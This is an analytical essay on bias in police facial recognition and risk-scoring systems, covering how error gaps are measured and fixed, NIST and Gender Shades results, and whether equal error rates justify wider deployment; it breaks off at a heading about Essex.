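# When fixing a system's bias makes it easier to justify deploying it everywhere

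## Unequal error rates, how they are measured and how they are reduced

Algorithmic bias is a broad term, but in disputes over police cameras and risk scores it usually means that a computer system gives wrong answers more often about some groups of people than about others. Face-matching software may confuse one Black woman with another more often than it confuses one white man with another, or a court's scoring tool may overrate the danger from one group of defendants. Engineers can often reduce these differences, but people disagree about what should happen next.

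In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in 2020, partly because the force had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. Scientists at the National Physical Laboratory later tested the software and found a setting at which the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Police use of facial recognition cameras has since grown into a national programme. The test may not have caused that growth, but it gave the police a measurement to cite when people objected that the software was biased.

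Closing a gap in error rates between groups supports part of the case for wider use, because fewer wrongful stops mean less error harm, the harm a system does when it is wrong. But a camera that never errs can still end people's anonymity in the street. This is a use harm, which occurs even when the system is right. To judge how far closing the gap justifies using a system, and using it widely, readers need to know what engineers measure when they call a system biased and what they change when they report that they have fixed it.

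### What goes in and what comes out

Facial recognition software finds the face in a photograph, and a neural network turns it into a list of numbers called a template. The software compares two templates to produce a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold the operator has chosen. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains that the network has no built-in representation of any particular person; it mostly handles faces that were absent from its training data. A phone or a passport gate makes a one-to-one comparison, to check that two pictures show the same person. A one-to-many search compares one picture with a whole database. Live facial recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist in this way, while retrospective facial recognition compares a stored image, such as a CCTV still, with a database of photographs.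 The consequences of an error differ a good deal between the two kinds of comparison. When NIST, the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, published the 2019 study, Patrick Grother pointed out that a phone's failure to recognise its owner usually means trying again, whereas a wrong match in a one-to-many search puts somebody on a list for further scrutiny.

Predictive policing software uses records of the type, place and time of past crimes. Some products map the small areas where they forecast the most crime over the next shift, and commanders send patrols there. Others use arrest records and similar data on individuals to rank people by how likely they are to commit or suffer violence. Errors are harder to identify here than in facial recognition. Two photographs either show the same person or they do not, but when no crime is recorded in a marked area, the forecast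 may have been wrong, the patrol may have deterred someone, or a crime may have gone unreported.

A risk score reduces facts about a person to a number or a band such as "high". A court's tool might use age, past arrests and missed hearings, and a welfare office's might use income, household and earlier claims. Here too, officials set a threshold, above which they detain someone or open an investigation. The best-known gap in error rates concerns COMPAS, which some American courts use to estimate reoffending. It wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants, as Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) recount in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*.

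### Errors, thresholds and gaps

A false positive is a wrong match or flag, as when the system takes a passer-by for a wanted person. A false negative is a miss, as when a wanted person walks past unrecognised. The false positive rate is the share of people not on the watchlist who are wrongly flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of people on the watchlist who are missed. An error gap is the difference between two groups in either rate. The table uses invented numbers for two groups who pass the same camera, at two threshold settings.

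| Threshold | Group | False positives per 100,000 people not on the watchlist | Misses per 100 people on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A | 20 | 8 |
| 60 | B | 100 | 10 |
| 64 | A | 4 | 13 |
| 64 | B | 20 | 16 |

At a threshold of 60, the software applies the same rule to everyone, but members of group B still suffer five times as many false positives. The difference comes from the similarity scores. If the algorithm gives pairs of different people in group B somewhat higher scores than such pairs in group A, more of the group B pairs clear the threshold and are wrongly matched. Grother and colleagues note that a shift in scores affects people only once a threshold is applied, and that the vast majority of biometric systems use one fixed threshold.

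Whether the gap in the table is large depends on the arithmetic. It is 80 in 100,000, which sounds like very little, or a factor of five, which does not. Howard and colleagues examined two published formulas that make this choice in opposite ways. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate, from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, uses differences:

FDR = 1 − [α × (largest difference in false positive rate) + (1 − α) × (largest difference in miss rate)]

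The Inequity Rate, from scientists at NIST, uses ratios:

IR = (highest ÷ lowest false positive rate)^α × (highest ÷ lowest miss rate)^(1 − α)

Here α is the weight that the user gives to false positives. With α at one half and the threshold at 60, the invented system scores about 0.99 on the Fairness Discrepancy Rate, where 1 is perfectly fair. On the Inequity Rate it scores 2.5, where 1 is parity. So a vendor and a critic could describe the same camera as almost perfectly fair and as badly skewed, and neither would have made a mistake. Howard and colleagues applied both formulas to 126 real algorithms and found both hard to interpret. The ratio also breaks down when some group has no errors at all, because it then divides by zero. They proposed a third measure, built on the Gini coefficient that economists use for income inequality. (With risk scores the trouble goes deeper, since some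 measures of fairness provably conflict.)

The chance of a false match grows with the size of the database being searched. If the chance of a false match in a single comparison is FMR, and the database holds N people, the chance that a search returns at least one wrong person is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, or roughly N × FMR while that product is small. Many algorithms, though not all, follow this rule. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) works through an example with two groups. The database holds 1,000 people from each, and the software never confuses a member of one group with a member of the other. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 comparisons within the first group and 1 in 10 million within the second. The operator runs 20,000 searches on people from the first group and 80,000 on people from the second. The expected result is 200 false positives for the first group and 8 for the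 second, so the first group accounts for 20 per cent of the searches and 96 per cent of the false positives.

Detectives who search a CCTV still often set the threshold to zero and ask for a fixed number of candidates, say 50, and then none of this applies. If the person in the still isn't in the database, they get 50 wrong faces, whatever that person's race or sex. The false positive rate is then 100 per cent for everybody, so there is no gap between groups. Grother and colleagues write that what matters in these searches is how well the human reviewer chooses among the candidates. Studies have found people to be poor or uneven at that. Testing only the software's thresholded matches therefore leaves out a large part of retrospective police work.

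### Three ways to narrow a gap

A bias fix is any change that narrows an error gap. Developers can train on different data or write a different algorithm, and operators can move the threshold.

There is good but indirect evidence that better training data reduces unequal error rates. Many algorithms from Chinese developers lack the raised false positive rates on East Asian faces that Grother and colleagues at NIST found in software from elsewhere. The most likely explanation is that the Chinese developers trained on more East Asian faces, although the NIST team acknowledges that some other feature of the development may be responsible. An under-represented group can get equal accuracy only if someone collects more of its faces, which burdens the people photographed. IBM built its Diversity in Faces training set from Flickr pictures whose owners had licensed them for reuse, but the people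 in those pictures had never agreed to help train facial recognition.

A new algorithm can, in principle, help one group without hurting another. Developers can change the cost function, the quantity that training minimises, so that it penalises uneven error rates. Idemia, a French biometrics company, has publicly described how it evened out its false positives. Grother and colleagues also discuss software that reads skin texture finely enough to separate identical twins, and systems that require the iris to match as well as the face. Skin texture needs sharper images than most installations capture, and imaging an iris at a distance is too difficult and expensive for much surveillance. Even without these features, adopting a new algorithm means buying new software and testing it again.

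Moving the threshold takes no new software, so it is the fix a police force can apply by itself. The lower half of the table shows the drawback. Grother and colleagues describe a case with the same proportions. A system owner wants no more than one false match in 5,000 comparisons and gets that for one group, but then discovers a rate five times as high in another. Raising the threshold brings the second group's rate down to the target, but it also produces more misses in both groups and pushes the first group's false match rate below a target it already met.

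In the invented table, the gap in false positives shrinks from 80 per 100,000 to 16, while the ratio between the groups' rates stays at five and the gap in misses grows from two percentage points to three. An official could truthfully announce that the force had cut the false positive gap by four fifths. Separate thresholds for each group would avoid some of this, but the system would have to know a person's group before it compared the face, and Grother and colleagues discount the idea. A finding of equal errors therefore depends on the threshold as much as on the product. If the operator lowers the threshold again to catch more wanted people, the old gap comes back.

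### How the gap became public

Researchers had reported uneven accuracy in face software for years before the public heard much about it. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) brought the problem to wider attention with a bias audit, a test that measures and reports gaps between groups. Two existing collections of test photographs consisted of 79.6 and 86.2 per cent lighter-skinned people, so a product could do well on either and still fail on dark skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist settled the skin type labels. In April and May 2017 they used the portraits to test commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ that guess whether a face is male or female.

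The three products were 87.9 to 93.7 per cent accurate overall, but for darker-skinned women the error rate was 20.8 per cent with Microsoft's product, 34.5 with Face++ and 34.7 with IBM's. For lighter-skinned men, no product's error rate exceeded 0.8 per cent. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the faces and at least 61 per cent of the errors. Lower-quality portraits from African countries could have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the pictures were consistent and the range of skin types wide. They found the same pattern there, and all of Microsoft's errors in that subset involved darker-skinned women.

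All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups dropped from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, but IBM only halved its gap, from 34.4 to 16.7. Overall error also fell, so in this case the companies did not sacrifice accuracy for fairness. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 per cent of darker-skinned women. Public naming looks like the reason for the difference, but nobody had tested those two companies in 2017, so their rate of progress is unknown. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent on darker-skinned women in its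 own replication, compared with 17 per cent in the outside test. Much of that difference came from IBM's decision to count only the answers in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident.

*Gender Shades* tested software that guesses a person's sex. Grother and colleagues complained that people were citing it against facial recognition, which matches a face to a name, and they set out to measure the equivalent gaps there. Their 2019 study tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from American mugshots, immigration applications, visa files and border crossings. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. Rates of missed matches usually differed by less than a factor of 3. On the immigration photographs, false positives were most common among West African, East African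 and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans, and they were two to five times as common among women as among men. On mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rate.

The pattern for misses was partly the reverse. On mugshots, Black faces had the lowest miss rate of any group. That would fit an algorithm that generally gives Black faces high scores and so matches them too readily, though Grother and colleagues warn that the time between photographs may explain it instead. With the poorer border photographs, people from Africa and the Caribbean were missed more often. A claim that software "works worse" on a group is therefore unclear unless it specifies the type of error and the kind of photograph.

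The industry's best evidence came from the same study. Six developers, including Idemia and the Japanese firm NEC, had submitted one-to-many algorithms with no detectable gap in false positives. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, argued in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that such results would be impossible if bias were inherent in the technology. It was right on that narrow point, but most of the algorithms did show gaps. An agency typically runs just one algorithm, so whether a police force's system has a gap depends on which one it bought.

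### What NIST measures now

NIST continues to test algorithms, and its *FRTE Demographics* page, last updated in March 2025, reports each one's best and worst false match rate across 50 groups: five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. Each comparison uses good frontal portraits of two different people of the same sex, age band and region, with the threshold set at a nominal rate of 3 false matches per 100,000. Such pairs are harder to tell apart. An earlier study for the Department of Homeland Security, cited by Grother and colleagues, found that pairing strangers by age, sex and race gave about a hundred times as many false positives as pairing them at random. NIST measures misses separately, by comparing airport entry photographs of middling quality with good portraits, because misses depend heavily on lighting and camera angle, whereas gaps in false positives persist even in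 excellent pictures.

The error rates Grother presented in June 2026 are still very uneven. With a single threshold, an Innovatrics algorithm from March 2023 confused two Polish men aged 20 to 35 in about 1 in 16,000 comparisons. The rate was about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65, more than 200 times the rate for the Polish men. In a one-to-many test, he set each algorithm's threshold to give a false positive in about 1 in 500 searches on Eastern European women. At that setting, one algorithm returned a false positive in about 1 in 16 searches on East Asian women. Even with these gaps, the algorithms are very accurate overall. When Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a database of 12 million other people, current algorithms found it by searching with a 2014 photograph of him in full profile.

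Vendors compete on these tables. In 2022 Idemia announced near-identical false match rates across groups and called its algorithm more than twice as fair as the 20 most accurate rivals, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. The claim concerns one-to-one comparisons of still photographs, so it does not establish how the software would perform on video from a busy street, where faces are small and people look away. The tables also have no pass mark. Grother and colleagues observed in 2019 that nobody had formally specified how large a gap any biometric application could tolerate, and in his 2026 slides Grother still distinguished NIST's benchmarks from certification.

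## The argument from equal error rates to wide deployment

NIST publishes no pass mark, so a good test result does not by itself tell a police force where to put its cameras or how many to buy. Somebody has to argue from the result to the decision. People seldom make that argument in full, but with the missing steps filled in it goes like this:

1. The main objection to the system was its error gap.
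2. Engineers have closed the gap.
3. An objection no longer counts once someone has met it.
4. The system's benefits outweigh whatever objections remain.
5. What is acceptable in one place is acceptable in many.

Therefore the authorities may use the system widely.

Steps 4 and 5 would be enough to justify wide deployment on their own. If the benefits outweigh the remaining objections, and what is fine in one town is fine in all of them, it hardly matters what the main objection used to be. The discussion of error gaps makes step 4 look easy to establish, because once the main objection is gone, the remaining ones seem minor. But the "main" objection can mean the one people raise most often or the one that weighs most, and these may be different. Anyone who assumes they are the same accepts step 4 without an argument for it.

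Supporters and critics of this argument also tend to treat three claims as one: the logical claim that closing the gap removes the reason against using the system, the causal claim that closing it leads to wider use, and the evaluative claim that wider use is bad. A person can accept some of these and reject others. For example, a police chief can believe that the fix resolves the critics' objections and look forward to the wider use, while a campaigner who thinks it resolves none of them can still fear that officials will use it to justify expanding the system.

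The three claims also need different evidence. We can check the logical claim by comparing what opponents objected to with what the engineers fixed. The causal claim needs meeting minutes, budgets and dates showing that officials waited for a test result and acted on it, and ideally a comparison with a similar place where no fix arrived. The evaluative claim needs a record of how the wider use affected people, and then a judgement about how much each effect matters.

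### What people objected to

In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, surveyed 3,920 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports that 64 per cent supported police use and 11 per cent opposed it. When given a list of possible concerns, far more people chose the false identification of suspects (49 per cent) than bias (20 per cent). Misuse or hacking was chosen by 68 per cent, and a lack of control over the data police collect by 46 per cent. These results mostly reflect the views of people who support the technology, and the minority who oppose it may rank their concerns differently.

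A defender can answer that officials debate with campaigners, not a representative sample, and the campaigners talked about bias. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney who advocates limits on the technology, wrote in *The Troubling Future for Facial Recognition Software* (2022) that bias was a major ethical concern behind many of the demands for bans and pauses. If opponents chose to put the error gap first, officials can fairly hold them to that objection.

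The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, suspected that the choice was not quite sincere. In ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), Michael McLaughlin and Daniel Castro complain that many critics call facial recognition inaccurate but refuse to say what accuracy would satisfy them, which suggests that they "oppose it for other reasons". Some of them probably do, and closing the error gap would not answer their main objection. McLaughlin and Castro accept that reasonable people may disagree about when to use the technology.

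### Whether the gap has closed

News reports and defenders of facial recognition drew opposite lessons from the test results that NIST published in December 2019. MIT Technology Review correctly reported that most of the industry's algorithms performed worse on non-white faces. McLaughlin and Castro reasonably argued that governments should use only the best algorithms, so they looked mainly at those and correctly reported "vanishingly small" differences between groups.

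In ITIF's figures, too, the absolute differences are small even where the ratios are large. When NIST set thresholds to give false positives in 0.01 per cent of comparisons between white men, more than half of 17 leading one-to-one algorithms had false-positive rates of 0.03 per cent or less for Black men, Asian men and white women. One algorithm, from the firm Camvi, wrongly matched American Indian women 13 times as often as white men, but still at a rate of barely more than 1 in 10,000. At least six of ten leading one-to-many algorithms gave more false positives for Black men than for white men at one threshold and fewer at another.

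Writers at Privacy SOS, a civil liberties site, objected that NIST had used standardised pictures, and predicted larger gaps on the poor-quality surveillance footage that police often use for searches. In 2026 the psychologists Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray, writing about their surveys on the University of Reading's research blog, said that the systems now used in Britain and America are not less accurate on non-white faces. But they also report that the leading algorithms in NIST's tests still give slightly more false positives for non-white faces, at rates below 0.5 per cent.

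Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the US National Security Agency, thinks a gap of that size should not matter. *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition* (Baker, 2022) traces the old disparities largely to bad lighting and a shortage of minority faces in the training data. At US border controls, where officials improved the lighting, the error rate for women fell from 1.7 per cent in 2017 to 0.2 per cent in 2019, below the rate for men. Baker concedes that matching a traveller to a passport is the easiest kind of test. He also compares the software to medicine, since many drugs work somewhat better in men than in women. Doctors and regulators respond by adjusting doses and requiring prescriptions and warnings, rather than by banning the drugs as sexist.

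This is a good answer to anyone who demands identical error rates before any use, but a weaker argument for wide use. Regulators test a drug before doctors may prescribe it, and the patient can usually decline it, whereas nobody decides case by case whether to use a camera on a pedestrian, who may not notice it. The comparison also changes step 2 from "engineers have closed the gap" to "the gap is small enough", so somebody has to decide how small a gap is acceptable. McLaughlin and Castro accept this, and ask government to set accuracy standards for the systems it deploys.

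### What a fix earns

If the gap in error rates really has closed, the objection based on it should lapse for the conditions that were tested. There are also practical reasons to drop it. Vendors who gain nothing from closing one gap have little reason to spend money on closing the next, and officials have no reason to listen to opponents who never concede a point. ITIF's complaint about critics who refuse to set a goal is fair in this respect.

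But fixing a system's bias only removes an objection to it without giving a reason to want it, and the fix can strengthen other objections. In their 2018 essay *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Powles and Nissenbaum imagine a facial recognition system that works badly on women of colour because too few of them appear in the training data. Engineers who add more of these women's faces help to perfect "vast instruments of surveillance and classification". The system can then track women it used to misidentify. If the police already watch a group closely, its members may be worse off with software that recognises them well.

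Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum, both scholars of technology and society, make a broader objection: work on bias distracts people from asking whether to build a system at all. They argue that companies, which present the spread of AI as inevitable, admit bias as a "strategic concession" because this reduces the problem to one that engineers can work on. Each small gain in fairness then counts as a victory, even if it only changes who suffers.

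The essay argues for this diversion without measuring it. It is just as plausible that *Gender Shades* drew people into a debate about surveillance that they would otherwise have ignored. Powles and Nissenbaum also hold that bias is a social problem, which automation can never adequately solve. The campaigner Gracie Bradley, quoted in Statewatch's *Beyond Bias*, goes further, saying that "you'd have to eradicate discrimination in society" first. Her claim is too strong for error gaps in face matching, because algorithms from six developers had no detectable gap in false positives in 2019, even though discrimination persisted. Her claim is far more plausible for predictive policing, where past police activity shapes the data.

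### Benefits, and the biased human alternative

Testing for gaps in error rates cannot establish that a system's benefits outweigh the remaining objections. Defenders often cite arrests as a benefit. In the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the policing minister, Sarah Jones, credits live facial recognition with 962 arrests by London's Metropolitan Police in a year. The cameras do find people, but the figure does not show how many of them officers would have found anyway, or what else the same money and officers could have done.

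Law enforcement agencies in San Diego ran 25,102 facial recognition searches in 2018 without tracking how well they worked. ITIF estimated that a leading algorithm would have produced 13 false positives and 33 misses in those searches, if half of them had a true match in the database and the threshold allowed one false positive per 1,000 searches without a match. The estimate also assumes pictures as good as NIST's. Even if it is right, it shows only that there would have been few errors, not how much good the searches did.

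A better defence compares the software with the people who would otherwise do the job. In *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition*, Dooley, Downing and colleagues (2021) gave the same questions to 545 members of the public and a range of algorithms. Some questions asked whether two photographs showed the same person, and others asked which of nine faces matched a tenth. All the faces in a question shared a sex and a skin type, so nobody could use those traits to rule faces out. Humans and academic algorithms both did worse on women and darker-skinned people, to a similar degree, but the algorithms were more accurate overall. People also did better on faces that resembled their own. The commercial products made so few mistakes that the researchers could not measure any major disparity.

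The human participants were not experts and the faces belonged to celebrities, so the results may not apply to a detective working from a blurred still. But Ritchie and Gray cite two standard face-matching tests on which people's error rates reached 32.5 and 34 per cent. Biometric Update's *Biometrics group comes out swinging after NIST face scan report* reports a biometrics trade group's claim that the best algorithms beat the average of every human group, including skilled forensic examiners. So good software probably reduces harm from errors where a police officer would otherwise compare faces by eye, and it may reduce it most for the people whom officers misidentify most, which is a real reason to use it more.

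The comparison is much less help with live facial recognition. Walsh recalls that in 2018 Chinese police used software to pick out a wanted man at a concert attended by 60,000 people, and remarks that "Human eyes cannot do that." Without the camera, the police would have let nearly everyone pass unidentified, so the software wasn't replacing people who did the same job badly. A defender might reply that officers already stop people who vaguely resemble someone on a wanted list, and that a camera could replace some of those stops. It could, but showing that it does would require figures on stops before and after the camera was introduced.

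Human error also weakens the safeguard on which Baker relies most. Baker argues that the police can "largely wash out" any discriminatory effect by having an officer confirm each match by eye. A compulsory check can only cancel matches, so it cannot add false positives to those the software produces. But the software selects the strangers who look most like the suspect, and an officer who is worse at telling apart faces of another race will cancel fewer of the wrong matches for that race. Baker also doubts that being "difficult to recognize" leads to wrongful arrests. That may be true of misses, but two years earlier Grother and colleagues had found the larger gaps in false positives.

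### From one place to many

Public acceptance of facial recognition depends on where it is used. In the Home Office survey, 81 per cent accepted live facial recognition at airports and 61 per cent in shopping centres and high streets, but only 37 per cent on residential streets. Similarly, 79 per cent thought it always or usually acceptable in high-crime areas, compared with 36 per cent in low-crime ones.

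Americans make similar distinctions. Kugler (2023), in *Public Perceptions Can Guide Regulation of Public Facial Recognition*, found them comfortable with facial recognition when it is used against serious crime or in controlled places such as airports and schools, but often uncomfortable with casual monitoring of streets and parks. Kugler warns against treating comfort with specific uses as comfort with universal use. RAND's *Public Perceptions of U.S. Government Uses of Artificial Intelligence* likewise reports that support depends more on the application than on the technology.

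Majorities can be wrong about what is acceptable, and the defender has a decent reply. A robbery victim in a quiet town has the same claim on the police as one in central London, so anyone who would refuse the technology to the quiet town owes its residents a reason. The defender can also argue that if each new site passes its own test of need, the number of sites is no objection. This reply supports a weaker version of step 5, in which the technology is acceptable wherever the conditions that justified it recur. It doesn't cover effects that build up across sites, such as the total number of wrongful stops or people having nowhere left to walk unidentified.

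### Walsh's warning

Walsh expects software to become better than people at recognising faces, and less biased. Government agencies will then be "morally obliged" to use it, Walsh writes, because it will make fewer mistakes. Opponents who relied on bias will have no argument left or, worse, their argument will support using the cameras. Walsh's own concerns are privacy and the right to protest, which better software does not address. The moral obligation does not follow from fewer mistakes alone, though, because an agency has a duty to use the more accurate option only if somebody has to do the task at all.

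The usual reply is that arguments about bias worked. Baker, who thinks them mistaken, blames them for bans or restrictions in many cities and at least five states, and for driving large American companies out of the market. Baker has a motive to exaggerate the damage, but a payments blog at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta had less at stake. Its post *Facial Recognition Bias* (2020) also attributes the companies' refusal to sell to police to reports of bias. Opponents can also argue in the alternative, as lawyers often do, that the system is biased and that the police should not use it like this even if it were not. But a city council might remember only the claim about bias.

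This reply is awkward for the people who make it, because if evidence of bias was enough to get sales stopped and laws passed, evidence of a fix may be enough to get sales restarted and laws loosened. People who rely on arguments about bias therefore have to take Walsh more seriously the more successful those arguments have been.

### Whether a fix brings wider use

Fixing a system can lead to wider use by increasing public support for it. In December 2018 the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, polled 3,151 American internet users. If the software were right 80 per cent of the time, 39 per cent would let police use it to find suspects and 32 per cent would not. At 90 per cent accuracy the figures were 47 and 25, and support rose again when the software was always right. The question was hypothetical and varied only the accuracy, so the answers probably exaggerate how much accuracy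 affects support.

In January 2023, Kugler tested the same idea in an experiment with 608 Americans. Some read that facial recognition was highly accurate on good photographs and improving. The rest read that it was still less accurate on poor photographs, and on women and ethnic minorities in particular. Both accounts were true but selective, and they changed what people believed. Only 3 per cent of those who read the favourable account thought the technology "not very effective", compared with about a quarter of the others.

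After the good news, participants were more comfortable with all five uses Kugler described, from identifying a car thief to searching a city's cameras for a missing child. But the difference was modest, accounting for roughly 2 to 3 per cent of the variation between people, and most participants were comfortable with most of the uses even after the bad news. The bad news combined general inaccuracy with an error gap, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. No participant read that a gap had existed and engineers had closed it, which is the message an official would want to send.

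Ritchie and Gray surveyed 1,107 people across the United Kingdom in 2020 and 1,001 in England and Wales in January 2026. The software improved between the surveys, but the share of people who felt comfortable with police searching for people on watchlists rose only from 79 to almost 80 per cent. The share who trusted the police to use the technology responsibly fell from 63 to about 55 per cent. Many people may not have heard that accuracy had improved.

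Trust in the police may matter more than any test result. In the Home Office survey, 81 per cent of people who trusted the police completely were supportive, compared with 30 per cent of those who did not trust them at all. The Pew Research Center (2022) asked US adults whether letting people without criminal records opt out of police databases would make the technology more acceptable. Among Black adults, 35 per cent said yes, compared with 45 per cent of white adults and 47 per cent of Hispanic adults. An opt-out does not fix bias, but the result suggests that the people most exposed to an error gap may not be the first to welcome closing it.

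Officials can also expand a system without any fix. San Diego's police used facial recognition from 2012 to 2019, and British police have had a national tool for retrospective searches since 2014. Both started years before NIST published its 2019 results on demographic gaps. When British ministers explained in 2025 why they wanted police to use the technology "at significantly greater scale", they cited arrests and a promise to halve knife crime and violence against women and girls. The Home Office said a confusing legal framework was holding the police back, and it listed bias among the concerns to address.

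Better overall accuracy could also explain wider deployment. In *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* (2021), the Security Industry Association, a trade group, credits improved performance with "driving widespread adoption". The group has a commercial interest in this explanation, but it is plausible. It is also hard to test, because new algorithms often improve accuracy and narrow error gaps at the same time. Low cost encourages expansion too, since a police force that already has a camera and a watchlist pays almost nothing to scan another thousand faces. Vendor lobbying is less independent of bias fixes, because small error gaps are part of what lobbyists advertise. A bias fix most likely removes an obstacle for officials who already had other reasons to expand deployment.

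### Whether wider use is bad

Even proof that equal error rates lead to wider deployment wouldn't settle whether wider deployment is bad. Baker thinks the restrictions are harmful because they deprive governments of an efficient tool and leave the market mainly to Chinese and Russian companies. Powles and Nissenbaum think private companies get the benefits while society suffers much larger harms. Data on solved crimes and wrongful stops could narrow this disagreement, but the two sides would still disagree about how much it matters to be able to walk down a street unidentified.

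There is a little evidence that live facial recognition would keep some people away from public areas. In the Home Office survey, 17 per cent of people said they would consider avoiding an area that used it or spending less time there, and another 4 per cent said they would avoid the area completely. Ethnic minority respondents were more likely to give these answers. Two thirds said it would make no difference, and 8 per cent said they would be more willing to go. But people may overstate the trouble they would take to avoid facial recognition. About a quarter of the Americans Kugler questioned said they would rather queue for 25 minutes at an airport to see a human officer than let a machine check their face, and Kugler suspects that some of them would not actually wait.

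## Harms that remain when a system works equally well for everyone

Suppose the police use software to identify people in camera footage of a protest. If officers arrest a bystander because the software mistook him for a wanted man, that is an error harm. A use harm can occur even when the software correctly identifies marchers, because some of them may stay home next time. A more accurate algorithm would not prevent that harm, and might identify more of the marchers.

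Fixing a system's bias changes how often it is wrong and about whom. This can reduce the harm caused by errors, often for the people who suffer most of it. It doesn't reduce the harm caused by how correct matches are used, and a fix that reduces missed matches can increase that harm by producing more correct ones. Correct matches also do good, which may outweigh the harm, but error rates don't measure whether it does, even when they are low and equal across groups.

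### A fair system for turning people into food

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) is a satire about a system that does nearly all its harm when it works as intended. In it, a company called Logan-Nolan Industries turns old people into a nutritious slurry to deal with food shortages and an ageing population. One algorithm searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties. Another uses photographs to pick out people who look older than 60, and drones collect anyone who meets both criteria. Focus groups dislike the plan, so the company asks researchers to make the system fair, accountable and transparent, three principles that guide much academic work on the ethics of algorithms.

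The researchers audit 900 photographs and find that the system selects 44.6 per cent of white cisgender men to be killed, but a smaller share of every other group, and only 0.7 per cent of one. The engineers respond by collecting pictures and social data from 3,000 more people, particularly women, trans people and people of colour. After retraining, the rate for every group lies between 41.2 and 56.9 per cent. The company has reached rough parity by killing more people in every other group, while the rate for white cisgender men has stayed the same.

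For accountability, the drone gives each selected person ten seconds to object. Relatives can appeal within 30 days, and the company offers a replacement elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone reads out the variables and scores behind the decision, and a public website lets people try the model on themselves and collects their data.

The satire by Keyes and colleagues is a counterexample to the claim that a system is acceptable if it is fair, accountable and transparent. They imagine a critic who complains that the audit ignored the real problem, which is that "they're making people into sausage". A defender of the three principles could fairly object that ten seconds with a drone is a parody of accountability, and that a company truly answerable to its victims would have had to stop. The satire therefore shows only that box-ticking accountability is not enough. The same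 objection doesn't work for fairness, because the system would have been unacceptable however equally it treated different groups.

In the invented audit, the researchers promise to compare false positives and false negatives, but they report how often the system selects each group instead. The mismatch may be part of the joke. They could hardly separate false positives from correct selections, because choosing anyone to be made into slurry is wrong.

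*Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), a sequel by a group that includes Keyes and Hutson, satirises attempts to align language models with the values of different communities. The company now has a standard of correctness. Its product is accurate when it mulches women, immigrants or dissidents at the rate the local community prefers, and it is rarely off by more than three percentage points. The target itself is the harm, so reducing the error does not help the people selected for mulching.

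Neither satire shows that any real system is like this. In both, correct use means killing people and the benefit is food, so readers don't need to weigh the harm against the benefit. Police cameras, by contrast, help find people wanted for rape and domestic abuse, so anyone who thinks the harm from using them is still too great has to argue for that separately.

### Two arguments against being recognised

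Nabil Hassein, a software developer and organiser in Brooklyn, raised the problem about a real technology, facial recognition, before *Gender Shades* appeared. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, Hassein (2017) supports unbiased software "abstractly" but asks who would gain from machines that reliably identify Black people. Hassein argues that the police and the state will control facial recognition wherever it matters, and will use it against Black people. One example is the Baltimore police, who used it to identify people in the uprising after Freddie Gray's death. Hassein concludes that Black people have no reason to help the software recognise them, and that its failures may even give them some temporary cover.

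Much depends on whether the reader shares the view of Hassein, a police and prison abolitionist, that the mission of the police is inherently racist. A reader who thinks the police sometimes protect Black people, for instance by finding the man who robbed a Black shopkeeper, will count a missed match as a loss to that shopkeeper. The hope that bad software will hide Black people from the police is also doubtful. Such software can produce extra wrongful matches without hiding anyone, and the algorithms in NIST's 2019 tests missed Black faces least often on mugshots, though not on poorer photographs.

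In *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI* (2019), Luke Stark, then a researcher at Microsoft, argues that the technology would remain "irredeemably discriminatory" even if it mapped every face perfectly, no matter who controlled the cameras. Facial recognition turns faces into numbers, then compares and ranks them. Racism has long worked in a similar way, by reducing bodies to measurable signs and presenting the resulting order as natural. Stark concludes that the software strengthens racial thinking whatever its makers intend, much as plutonium is toxic because of its structure. Governments allow plutonium only for a few specialised jobs, such as powering space probes. Stark would likewise ban facial recognition for almost all purposes, with a possible exception for devices that help people with impaired sight.

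Stark's argument is weakest where it moves from measuring faces to sorting people by race. Software can compare two faces without labelling anybody's race, and Stark offers no measurement of whether people who use it become more racist. Stark also makes an exception for an aid for blind people, which attaches numbers to faces too. If that use is acceptable, attaching numbers to faces cannot be enough to rule out a system, and Stark must be weighing harms against benefits. That weighing is the sound part of the essay. Facial recognition offers little gain where a less invasive way of confirming identity works as well, and equal error rates do not increase that gain.

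### Essex: cameras that recognised Black people better

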